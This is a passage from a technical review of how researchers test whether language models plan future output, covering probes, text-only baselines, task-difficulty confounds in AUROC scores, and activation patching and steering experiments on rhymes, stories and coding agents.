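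The gap is a property of an architecture and a dataset. A small gap means that a network can do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular network may still pre-cache. To examine the ordinary GPT-2, the researchers trained a second network that used GPT-2's earlier activations but was optimized only for the present prediction. Its error was only 0.02 lower, so GPT-2 had sacrificed little present accuracy to prepare for future predictions.

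Larger models may differ. In the Pythia family of language models, the gap grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2, because these networks started from ordinary pretrained versions and both kinds of training then continued for a relatively short time. Qwen3-32B, in which Ma and Rui looked for rhymes, is more than ten times the size of the largest Pythia model tested.

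The task matters too. Padding the numbers in multiplication problems with extra zeros gives a network more positions at which to compute. This improved an ordinary network's accuracy, but a myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network learned to work on the answer while reading the zeros, even though the zeros themselves don't require that work.

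### A baseline that reads only the text

Retraining a large model myopically takes a lot of compute, and the result is a different model from the one that produced the original finding. A text-only baseline takes less compute. It predicts the same future property from the text so far, without using the network's activations. In the two-state chain, a baseline that uses the last symbol predicts exactly as well as the best probe, which is a good reason not to interpret the probe's success as planning.

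*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to stories. Four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, gpt-6-sol, picked out 23,355 main events from the 2,000 stories. It labelled each event as internal (a change in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives), social (a change in relationships) or world-state (a change in the physical or external situation), and an event could have more than one label. Three people checked 30 of the stories. A majority accepted 91.9% of the extracted events, but also 28.6% of the minor actions included as difficult non-events, so the boundary of a "main event" is somewhat loose.

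At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of events that had not yet begun. The text-only baselines used the same kind of probe on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate Google model produced from the story so far. One of the two main baselines embedded the whole text at once, and the other split it at the ends of events and averaged the embeddings of the pieces. The researchers trained the probes and baselines on 300 stories per model and tested them on 100 others.

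The scores below are average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels. Average precision measures how well a predictor ranks events that have a label above events that lack it. For each label, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a constant prediction scores the label's frequency.

| Model | Activations | Whole text | Averaged pieces | Last three sentences | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
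| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.430 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.473 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.466 |

The activations predicted event types significantly better than both main text baselines only for the next event. Gemma's advantage over the better baseline was 0.081 for the next event, 0.012 for the one after, and slightly negative for the third. In Mistral, the averaged pieces of text predicted the fifth event significantly better than the activations did. The models would appear to look far ahead if the activations were compared only with the constant prediction, which they significantly outperformed for at least the next four events in every model and for the next nine in Gemma.

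Much of the apparent horizon could therefore come from persistence, as in the Markov chain. A story about a quarrel tends to contain more social events, and a predictor can learn that from the text. Jung and colleagues suggest that characters, relationships and unresolved conflicts may make certain kinds of event more likely without determining which one comes next. In three of the four models, the last three sentences predicted the next event better than either of the longer texts, which also suggests that much of the information is in the recent situation.

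The advantage for the next event is better evidence that the activations contain information about what is coming. It may still reflect little more than preparation for the next few words, although events are about 344 characters apart on average. The lack of a significant advantage at greater distances is also inconclusive, because OLMo's activations stayed about 0.027 ahead of the better baseline for the second, third and fourth events, and a larger test set might show that the difference is real.

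Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo by adding the direction that predicted a social event next to its activations throughout the story. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24 points. Gemma's activations predicted social events about as well as OLMo's, but both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share at high strengths and eventually ruined the stories. The OLMo result shows that the direction can influence what kind of story the model writes. It does not show that the activation at the end of one event determines the next, because the intervention ran throughout the story.

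### Winning and losing against the text

The greedy-decoding argument implies that a text-only predictor could match any probe if it contained a copy of the network. So when a probe on activations beats a text baseline, this shows only that the future is easier to predict from the activations than from the baseline's representation of the text. Jung and colleagues make the same qualification and note that stronger text predictors have yet to be tried.

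Activations can also predict the future better than a baseline because they describe the present better. In the story with a hidden mood, suppose the last sentence alone implies a dark mood with probability 0.7, while the whole story implies it with probability 0.95. A baseline that reads only the last sentence would assign a probability of 0.58 to a dark mood four sentences later. A network that tracks the mood from the beginning would assign 0.68. If the later mood is in fact dark, the network's forecast is better, but only because its activations hold more accurate information about the story so far.

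If a probe predicts a future word no better than a baseline that sees only the text, the network may still be planning, because it may plan with information that is also in the text. For example, a baseline with a rhyming dictionary and a table of word frequencies might guess from "fright" that a couplet will end in "night", and be right as often as a probe at the line break. The network could still have represented "night" there and used it to choose "dawn" a few words before the rhyme. The more strongly a first line suggests its rhyme, the better the baseline will do, whether or not the network plans. Rejecting every planning claim in which the probe fails to beat the baseline would therefore reject some real cases of planning.

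## Regularities in the dataset

The way researchers collect examples can also make what comes later predictable. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset come from a template that begins "In one sentence" and the rest from one that begins "Explain in detail". A probe that detects the template can predict the length of a response before the network has written any of it. If a model picks option C for most of the history questions in a test, a probe that detects history questions can predict the option. Similarly, a rule for selecting chess puzzles can favour certain later moves.

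Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If two copies of a first line differ only by a comma, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can reuse the ending it learned in training.

### Two types of task

Suppose a dataset contains two equally common types of task, and a model fails 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. A probe gives every run of the hard type a high score for likely failure and every run of the easy type a low one. Researchers usually summarise such a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success, with ties counting as half. A failure comes from the hard type with probability 0.9, and a success comes from the easy type with probability 0.9, so

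AUROC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

Within either type, all runs have the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. The probe distinguishes the types very well but cannot predict which runs of the same type will fail.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a real case with the same numbers. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. They also split the pooled score into two parts:

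A_pooled = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

The weight w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. It is 0.18 in the two-task example, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one of their datasets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, w is about 0.0007. Ranking those pairs perfectly instead of guessing would directly raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. With only one attempt per task, the pooled score never compares runs of the same task, so w is zero.

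A probe that always gives the most common answer in the dataset has an AUROC of 0.50, so it gains nothing from that answer being frequent. But if different answers are frequent in different types of task, a probe can score above 0.50 just by recognizing the type of task.

### A horizon of 25 steps

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, claim that coding agents represent programs they have not yet written. They ran two open models on software tasks and trained linear probes to predict properties of the program several steps later, such as whether it would pass its tests. The probes stayed above chance up to about 25 steps ahead. They call this distance the "latent programming horizon" and describe it as how far ahead the model plans. For the model Laguna-XS.2 on the harder of two benchmarks, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass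 its tests was about 0.82 for the current program and 0.65 at 25 steps. It then levelled off and was still about 0.60 at 50 steps.

Persistence could account for part of this result. Each program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may often be the one the agent already has. Task difficulty could account for another part. If an agent rarely solves a task, its program will probably fail the tests both now and 50 steps from now. A signal of difficulty need not fade as the number of steps ahead grows, which would fit the levelling off.

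Silva and colleagues kept all runs of each task on the same side of the split between training and test data, and found that probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Neither check rules out the possibility that the probes were detecting task difficulty. A probe can learn what hard tasks have in common and recognise it in a new task, and shuffling the labels breaks every link to the outcome, including the one with difficulty.

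Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs from the same dataset to test whether activations early in a run could predict that it would fail. They cut each run after one, three, five or ten of the agent's turns and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token. They kept all attempts at a task in the same fold, so no task appeared in both the training and test data. They scored the probes within tasks, using only tasks with both a success and a failure. The average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one combination of layer and turn was significantly above chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen.

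The same activations predicted the length of the text so far with an R² of up to 0.98, and the software project a task came from with an AUROC of up to 1.00. A baseline using only three measures of length beat the best Laguna probe on pooled data at all four cut-offs, by 0.029 to 0.093. Within tasks, the baseline scored about 0.50.

These results do not directly refute the 25-step horizon, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from the first ten turns, while Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program from points throughout the run. The dataset is also too small to exclude a weak early signal. For Laguna, it can rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not 0.53. Most tasks have ten attempts, though, so an obvious next test would be to score the horizon probes within tasks.

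### Four tokens into a maths problem

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran this kind of test on a published result about mathematics. Joey David had reported in 2025 that a probe on a model's first few tokens of reasoning could predict whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut reconstructed the experiment using 128 problems and 256 attempts at each by the model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across all problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

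One predictor scored each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. It reached 0.981 on the pooled data without using the attempt itself. The same method reached 0.873 on 192,315 answers by another model, DeepSeek-R1, although it had only one other attempt to use for most problems. Published probes that predict whether reasoning is correct score between 0.79 and 0.95.

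The pooled AUROC in the reconstruction was indistinguishable from chance by the sixteenth token. Bulut interprets the early score as reflecting information about the problem that fades from the activations as the model writes. Without the comparison within problems, a reader could mistake the decline for evidence that the model forms a plan and then abandons it.

Some information about individual attempts remained. A probe trained on pooled data may learn problem difficulty, because it is the strongest signal, and miss a weaker one. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation before training a second probe, which performed at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because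 the model sometimes answered without reasoning. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses the same method on a different kind of language model, centring the activations within each problem, keeping all attempts at a problem in one fold, and scoring within problems.

### What grouping cannot fix

Grouped splits prevent memorisation only if the groups are large enough. Both programming tasks in the example come from the software project Django. If researchers group by task, Django tasks can appear in both the training and the test data, and a probe that detects the project can learn how often the agent fails on it. Grouping by project would prevent this, but would leave fewer independent groups to test on.

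Within-group scoring removes the advantage a probe gets from recognising a group, but it needs repeated attempts with different outcomes. It also cannot detect a plan that the network forms while reading the prompt. Suppose a model represents "night" at the line break after "fright", then writes "night" in only 70% of its attempts because it samples words at random. The activation at the line break is the same in every attempt, so any probe gives every attempt the same score, and the AUROC for that prompt is exactly 0.50. The test suits claims about how runs will differ, but it is too strict for the claim that a model planned a rhyme.

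When each prompt occurs only once, researchers can instead use a text-only baseline restricted to the prompt. Bulut's baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and the model's identity, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.85, a gain too small to distinguish from zero in that sample. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used question category as a proxy for difficulty and found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points.

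### Position in the sequence

Position can also reveal the label. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had the model Llama-3.1-70B write a plan near the start of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They replayed each run with the request for a plan and the model's reply removed, and compared the two activations just before each action:

contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. A linear probe used the activation from the run that contained the plan to predict the contrast at layer 32 for later actions, with an R² of 0.847 on held-out tasks. A baseline that used only the step number and its square reached 0.575, so more than half of the variation was predictable without any activations.

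Mehta and Datta regressed out the step number to separate the two. They fitted the quadratic baseline, subtracted its predictions, and found that the probe explained 56.6% of the remainder. This is good evidence that the activations contain information the fitted curve misses, but that information could still come from the step number. The true relation between step and contrast may not be quadratic, and step number was readable from layer 32 with an R² of 0.978, so the probe could have learned a more accurate curve than the baseline. Subtracting a separate average for each step would be a stricter test. In an exploratory check at layer 8, a related probe's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.588 when only examples from the same step were compared.

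Mehta and Datta also note that they chose layer 32 using all the tasks, including those they later tested on, which may make the probe look better than it is. Removing the exchange also shortens the text and shifts the position of every later token, so the contrast does not isolate the plan.

Regressing out covariates only controls for the ones the researcher has thought of, and it can remove real evidence of planning. If a network plans a long answer early, the answer's length is partly a result of that plan, so subtracting everything that length predicts would also remove some of the evidence of the plan.

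### Control labels that keep the position

The control tasks described earlier give each word a random label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted this idea to token position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two models answer questions from 25 tasks by reasoning step by step, then patched the activation at each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the patched run gave the correct answer, and trained a linear probe to predict this label. Activations from early in the reasoning tend to produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating position alone.

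Their "origin" control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, so only a probe that can identify positions will learn these labels. Their "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random, so the control score measures how well a probe can predict the labels from the positions' success rates alone. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the 25 tasks, and the selectivities are calculated from the unrounded scores.

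| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The probes can identify positions to some extent, but the actual pattern of success by position raises the AUROC only to 0.552 and 0.532, so position does not explain most of the probes' success.

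Question difficulty might still explain the probes' selectivity, because shuffling labels within a position also moves them between questions. If patches succeed at most positions for an easy question, a probe that detects easy questions will score well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, and the difference will count as selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions outside its training set, but a probe can detect difficulty in new questions too, as with the coding tasks. About 96% of the questions have activations with both labels, so they could hold difficulty constant by scoring the same probes within each question.

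### Transfer to a second dataset

A regularity that researchers accidentally created in one dataset may be absent from another, so it is useful to test a probe on a second dataset without retraining it, as Dong and colleagues also did. This check fails when both datasets share the regularity. When Silva and colleagues moved their probes between two benchmarks, the AUROC for passing all or more of the tests was between 0.63 and 0.78, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 without the move. But both benchmarks consist of software projects with test suites, and a task that looks hard in one may look hard in the other for similar reasons, in which case a probe for difficulty would also transfer.

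Researchers can check whether a suspected regularity transfers between tasks. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested probes on tasks they had not been trained on, the average AUROC was 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen. Probes trained on the within-position control labels scored only 0.518 and 0.507 on the other tasks' control labels. The pattern of positions barely transferred, so it cannot explain why the real probes did. The comparison does not rule out difficulty as an explanation, because the control labels do not preserve it.

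### Matched pairs

Matched pairs keep the present as similar as possible while the future differs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so difficulty is identical within a pair, and applies a probe to activations from before either answer states its result. On 73 pairs left out of training, the probe's AUROC was 0.740, while a baseline built from the question and the probabilities of the words written so far ranked 52% of pairs correctly.

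A second set of 237 pairs suggested a simpler explanation. In 78% of them, the incorrect attempt stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The pairs were not matched for how close each attempt was to answering, and the probe seems to have detected that difference.

The texts in a matched pair have to differ somewhere, because two runs of a network with exactly the same text so far have the same activations, and no probe can predict that they will end differently. The researcher has to choose which differences to allow. For couplets, a pair might consist of two first lines that both end in "fright", where the model ends one couplet with "night" and the other with "light". A probe cannot use the rhyme sound to tell the lines apart, but if only one of them mentions a lamp, it could predict "light" from that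 word, so such pairs still need a text-only baseline.

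## Information that can be read out but is not used

A probing result can pass all of these checks without showing that the network uses the information. Suppose the activation at a couplet's line break contains a number that is 1 if the first line rhymes with "night" and 0 if it doesn't, and every later computation gives that number a weight of zero. A probe that reads the number will identify perfectly whether the line rhymes with "night", but changing the number will not change the second line.

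Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and later layers can be insensitive to many combinations of them. Information at the line break can also go unused because of its position. It affects the rest of the second line only if attention copies it to later positions, or if it influences the first word of the line and the other words follow from that one. Training puts no direct pressure on the network to remove unused information, because that information causes no prediction errors. If copying a line's last word forward often improves a network's predictions, the network may copy it at every line break, even when no later computation uses it.

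### Tense and phrase boundaries

Researchers knew before the work on planning that a probe can read out information a network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. Probes on these networks still distinguished past from present tense in other sentences about as well as probes on networks trained with mixed tenses (82.8% and 82.9% accuracy for one architecture). Much of this information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it still made little difference whether tense could help with the task.

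Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about it. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could predict words from what was left of its final activations. Probes had found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information lowered it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%, so a little over half of that drop seems due to the part-of-speech information.

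Across the six properties the researchers studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property mattered. The phrase result has two limits. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the deletion. Also, when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered its prediction accuracy by 0.8 points.

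### Six attributes of an unwritten response

Dong and colleagues made their claim about planning without an intervention of this kind. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. For each prompt, they saved the activations from which the model would produce its first token, generated a response with greedy decoding, and labelled the response. They used two collections of prompts for each attribute.

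| Attribute | Prompts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | – |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | – |
| Animal in a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | 1 in 4 |
| Multiple-choice option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | 1 in 5 |
| Correctness of the answer | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | 1 in 2 |
| Stance matches the truth | CREAK, FEVER | 1 in 2 |

The probes had one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. Dong and colleagues tried different hidden sizes and model layers and reported the test score of the best combination. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the tuned models and less strongly in the base models. For the other four attributes, they reported F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions for a label that are right with the share of that label's examples that the probe finds. The labels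 were equally common, so F1 was close to accuracy. It was above the random baseline in every task.

Performance levelled off by 128 hidden units, so the result does not depend on very large probes. But even a small probe can do some computation itself, since the one that compared two staircase switches needed only two hidden units. The probes also worked, though less well, when they were trained on one collection and tested on another, such as GSM8K and then MATH. Dong and colleagues infer that the probes found patterns intrinsic to the task, but both collections may share the same cues, such as a story opening beside a pond, which makes a frog more likely.

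They also note that probes do poorly on the earliest layers and improve later, and take this as a sign of learned computation rather than simple correlation. But the prompts for each task end in the same few tokens. As at a couplet's line break, probe accuracy would therefore rise after the first layers even if attention only copied earlier words.

They also added activations from partly written responses to their dataset, cutting each response off a few tokens before the animal or the answer appeared. If the reported scores include those examples, the probes had an easier task than predicting from the prompt alone.

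Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of an answer before writing it. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the true lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better, still far worse than the probes. The researchers conclude that models have planning information they cannot report. But the same gap would appear if the probes were picking up length information that the models don't use to produce the response.

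### Replacing the end of the prompt

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment and added the missing intervention. They gave each model the first sentence of each of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For each model, they kept the responses that contained one of its four most common animals, usually at least 600, and trained a probe with 64 hidden units on the activation at the prompt's last token.

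On Llama-3-8B, one of Dong and colleagues' models, the probe's F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, similar to the original result. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The probe succeeded on Llama from the second layer, when the model has done little computation with which to choose an animal. This suggests that the probe may have relied on words copied from the opening sentence.

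Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with a random donor prompt that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the original prompt's last token with the donor's. They did this at every layer, so they could not miss the information by patching the wrong one. This guaranteed that the response began with the donor's first word, and all later words that attended to this position received the donor's information. If the probed activation determined the animal, the model should have written the donor's animal.

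The animal changed to match the donor in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and changed at all in fewer than 30%. Some of the matches may be due to chance. If a disrupted model chose at random among the other three common animals, a third of the changed responses would match the donor, which is 10% of all cases when 30% of responses change.

Hanna and Ameisen note that the patch worked more often on Llama-3-8B, the only model also tested in the original study, than on the Qwen3 models. They add that if several features help to choose the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them to have a strong effect. They could not patch Qwen3-32B, which had one of the better probe scores, because their software did not support it. They still consider planning unlikely here, partly because the text before the animal is rarely specific to it ("small, curious" could describe a cat as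 easily as a fox).

The experiment covers only one of the six attributes. Nobody has shown in the same way that the information about response length or reasoning steps is unused. Those attributes are harder to test because a donor's activation may carry information about a different problem as well as a different number of steps.

### The rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui probed and patched the same models, which makes it easier to see the difference between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. They studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed most of each second line, and had each model complete it. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets and used them to predict the final word of the model's own completion in the other 200.

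As a negative control, they had the models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and trained probes to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance.

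So activations do not generally reveal a token eight places ahead. But the control does not explain why couplets are different, because a word that has to rhyme with "fright" is also easier to predict from the text alone. Ma and Rui say that the line break may accumulate information about the rhyme word through attention without any later computation using it.

If the network copied the rhyme word equally to every later position, probes at the line break and at the next token should do about equally well. Probes at the line break did better, by up to 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model and 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, this gap was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest model of each family. The larger models therefore do something specific at the line break, but that does not mean they use the result.

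Ma and Rui patched activations from one first line (the donor) into another with a different ending, such as "fright" and "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines, with 95% intervals, that took the donor's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 (77–91) | 67 (57–75) |
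| Gemma-3-12B | 90 (83–94) | 0 (0–4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 (67–83) | 1 (0–5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 (66–82) | 2 (1–7) |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly depended on the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probes could predict the rhyme from an activation, but replacing that activation had almost no effect on the rhyme.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Patching one layer at a time showed where in Gemma-3-27B the line break begins to affect the rhyme. In early layers, a patch at the last word usually changed the rhyme, while a patch at the line break did not. The two effects crossed around layer 30, as the last word lost its influence and the line break gained it. The line break's effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of second lines took the donor's rhyme (95% interval, 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this shift a "representational handoff".

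The likely explanation is that attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break at about layer 30. A patch at the last word changes the copied rhyme only if it is made before that layer. After that, the line break already holds the original rhyme, and the second line takes its rhyme from there.

The handoff also gives some evidence that the network reads the line break in normal use. Ma and Rui point out that patching the line break might show only that it can influence the rhyme when someone inserts a foreign activation. But when they patched the last word after layer 30, the model usually kept the original rhyme, even though the last word now carried the donor's. It must have got the original rhyme from somewhere else, and the unpatched line break is the obvious candidate.

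They traced the copying to attention heads, the units within each attention layer that copy information separately. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Then they patched only the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the line break, and inserted these outputs into an otherwise normal run. With the five top-ranked heads, all in layers 28 and 30, 57% of second lines took the donor's rhyme, which is 90% of the peak effect of replacing the whole activation at the line break. Adding more heads eventually reduced the effect, to 32% with fifteen, and random sets of heads had no effect.

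This evidence comes from five pairs of first lines, with endings such as doom and dread or grief and pain, and 20 samples from each pair. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui correctly resampled pairs rather than individual lines to calculate the interval around 63%, but five pairs cannot represent the variety of English rhymes. The intervals in the table treat all 100 samples as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

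A second experiment supports the main pattern. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with the steering method of Maar and colleagues, using ten rhyme families and 100 training prompts for each. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the activation at the line break may represent a sound rather than a word. The patch counted as successful if the second line ended in any rhyme for the donor's last word. An activation that represented only the sound of "fear" would pass this test, and the model could choose "appear" much later. The result shows that the network moves a constraint on its future output to the line break and uses it there, but not that it has already chosen the line's last word.

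### What a failed patch leaves open

Negative results from patching can also mislead. Suppose a network stores a rhyme at the last word, the comma and the line break, and writes whichever rhyme most of these positions hold. Patching any one position leaves the original rhyme at the other two, so the output doesn't change. A researcher who patched each position separately would find no effect, even though the three positions together completely determine the rhyme.

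In Ma and Rui's search for attention heads, patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. But patching the top five together changed the rhyme in 46% of lines. If they had tested only single heads, they could have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

An intact copy of the information at one position can also weaken the effect of an intervention at another. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models and found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it was still somewhat weaker than steering at the first line's last word. They suggest that the unsteered last word still supplies the original rhyme directly to the second line. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that read both positions. Giving these heads the outputs they would have had under steering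 reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four examples.

A network can also recompute the information after the patch. In the couplets they examined, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line ending make the network attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. A patch at the line break cannot disturb this process, because the network can still attend to the first line. The network might form a short plan at that stage. In a minority of couplets, they found that a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night".

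Whether a patch appears to have an effect also depends on how the effect is measured. If a patch lowers the probability of the original rhyme from 95% to 80%, that rhyme is still the model's most probable ending, so a count of changed endings under greedy decoding would show no effect. Hanna and Ameisen counted changed animals this way. Measuring the probability of each animal might have revealed a weaker influence, although a weak influence would be little evidence that the model had planned its response.

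Failed steering is even harder to interpret, because steering depends on choosing the right direction. A probe finds a direction that predicts well, but the network may not use that direction. This may be why Jung and colleagues could predict upcoming events in Gemma's stories but not control them, although their steering pilot used only 30 stories per condition. Replacing the whole activation avoids the need to choose a direction, as well as the errors that patching only a few directions can introduce.

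A failed patch is therefore most informative about the activation it replaced. Hanna and Ameisen patched the position the probe had read, at every layer, so their result is direct evidence against the claim that the activation there determines which animal will appear. It is much weaker evidence against a plan spread over the whole prompt. The model could have represented a fox while processing the opening sentence and stored that information at several positions, only one of which was patched.

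The evidence against the line break as the source of the rhyme in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B is stronger, because it does not rest on failed patches alone. Patching the line break did not produce a new rhyme, but patching the last word with the same method did, so the method can change these models' rhymes. Patching the last word worked even in later layers, after many layers in which the line break could have copied the original rhyme. Any information still at the line break was therefore not enough to preserve that rhyme.

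Researchers could test the story prompts similarly by patching several positions together. Patching every position would amount to giving the model the donor's prompt, so it would produce the donor's animal whether or not it plans. A better test would patch every position after the opening sentence, including the instruction to introduce an animal. If the donor's animal appeared, something after the opening sentence must have carried it or the cues that suggest it. If the original animal appeared, the model could have chosen it either while reading the opening sentence or only when writing the word.

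## Patches that work through an unintended subspace

Replacing a whole activation, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes, can show that something in it affects the output, but not which part. Subspace patching is more precise because it changes the activation along only one or a few chosen directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can also introduce a new error, in which the patch changes the output exactly as intended but does so through a direction the network was not using.

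Let A be the run that supplies the new value and B the run that receives it. For a direction v of length one, the patch changes B's activation to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

where v·h measures how far the activation h extends along v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in run B.

### A flipped output with an untouched cause

Suppose a network takes a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and computes the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, x, 0). Its output is h₁ + 2h₃, which equals x and comes entirely from h₁ because h₃ is always 0. The second number, h₂, also equals x but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₂ disconnected. They call a direction like h₃ dormant, because it stays constant on normal inputs but would affect the output if something changed it.

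Suppose a researcher patches the direction v = (0, 1, 1)/√2 from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1. The first run's activation, (1, 1, 0), has component 1/√2 along v, and the second's, (−1, −1, 0), has component −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (0, 1, 1) to the second activation, which becomes (−1, 0, 1). The output is then −1 + 2 = 1, as if the input were x = 1, although h₁ is still −1.

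| Direction patched | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| h₁ | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| h₃ | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either part of v alone does nothing. Changing h₂ has no effect on the output, and h₃ is 0 in both runs, so there is no difference to copy. Patching along v works because h₂ differs between the runs, and the patch, which can only move along v, applies part of that difference to h₃. If v is (0, cos α, sin α), h₃ changes by cos α × sin α times the difference in h₂. Makelov and colleagues point out that this change is largest when the two parts of v are equal, so a method that searches for the most effective direction will tend to find an even mix.

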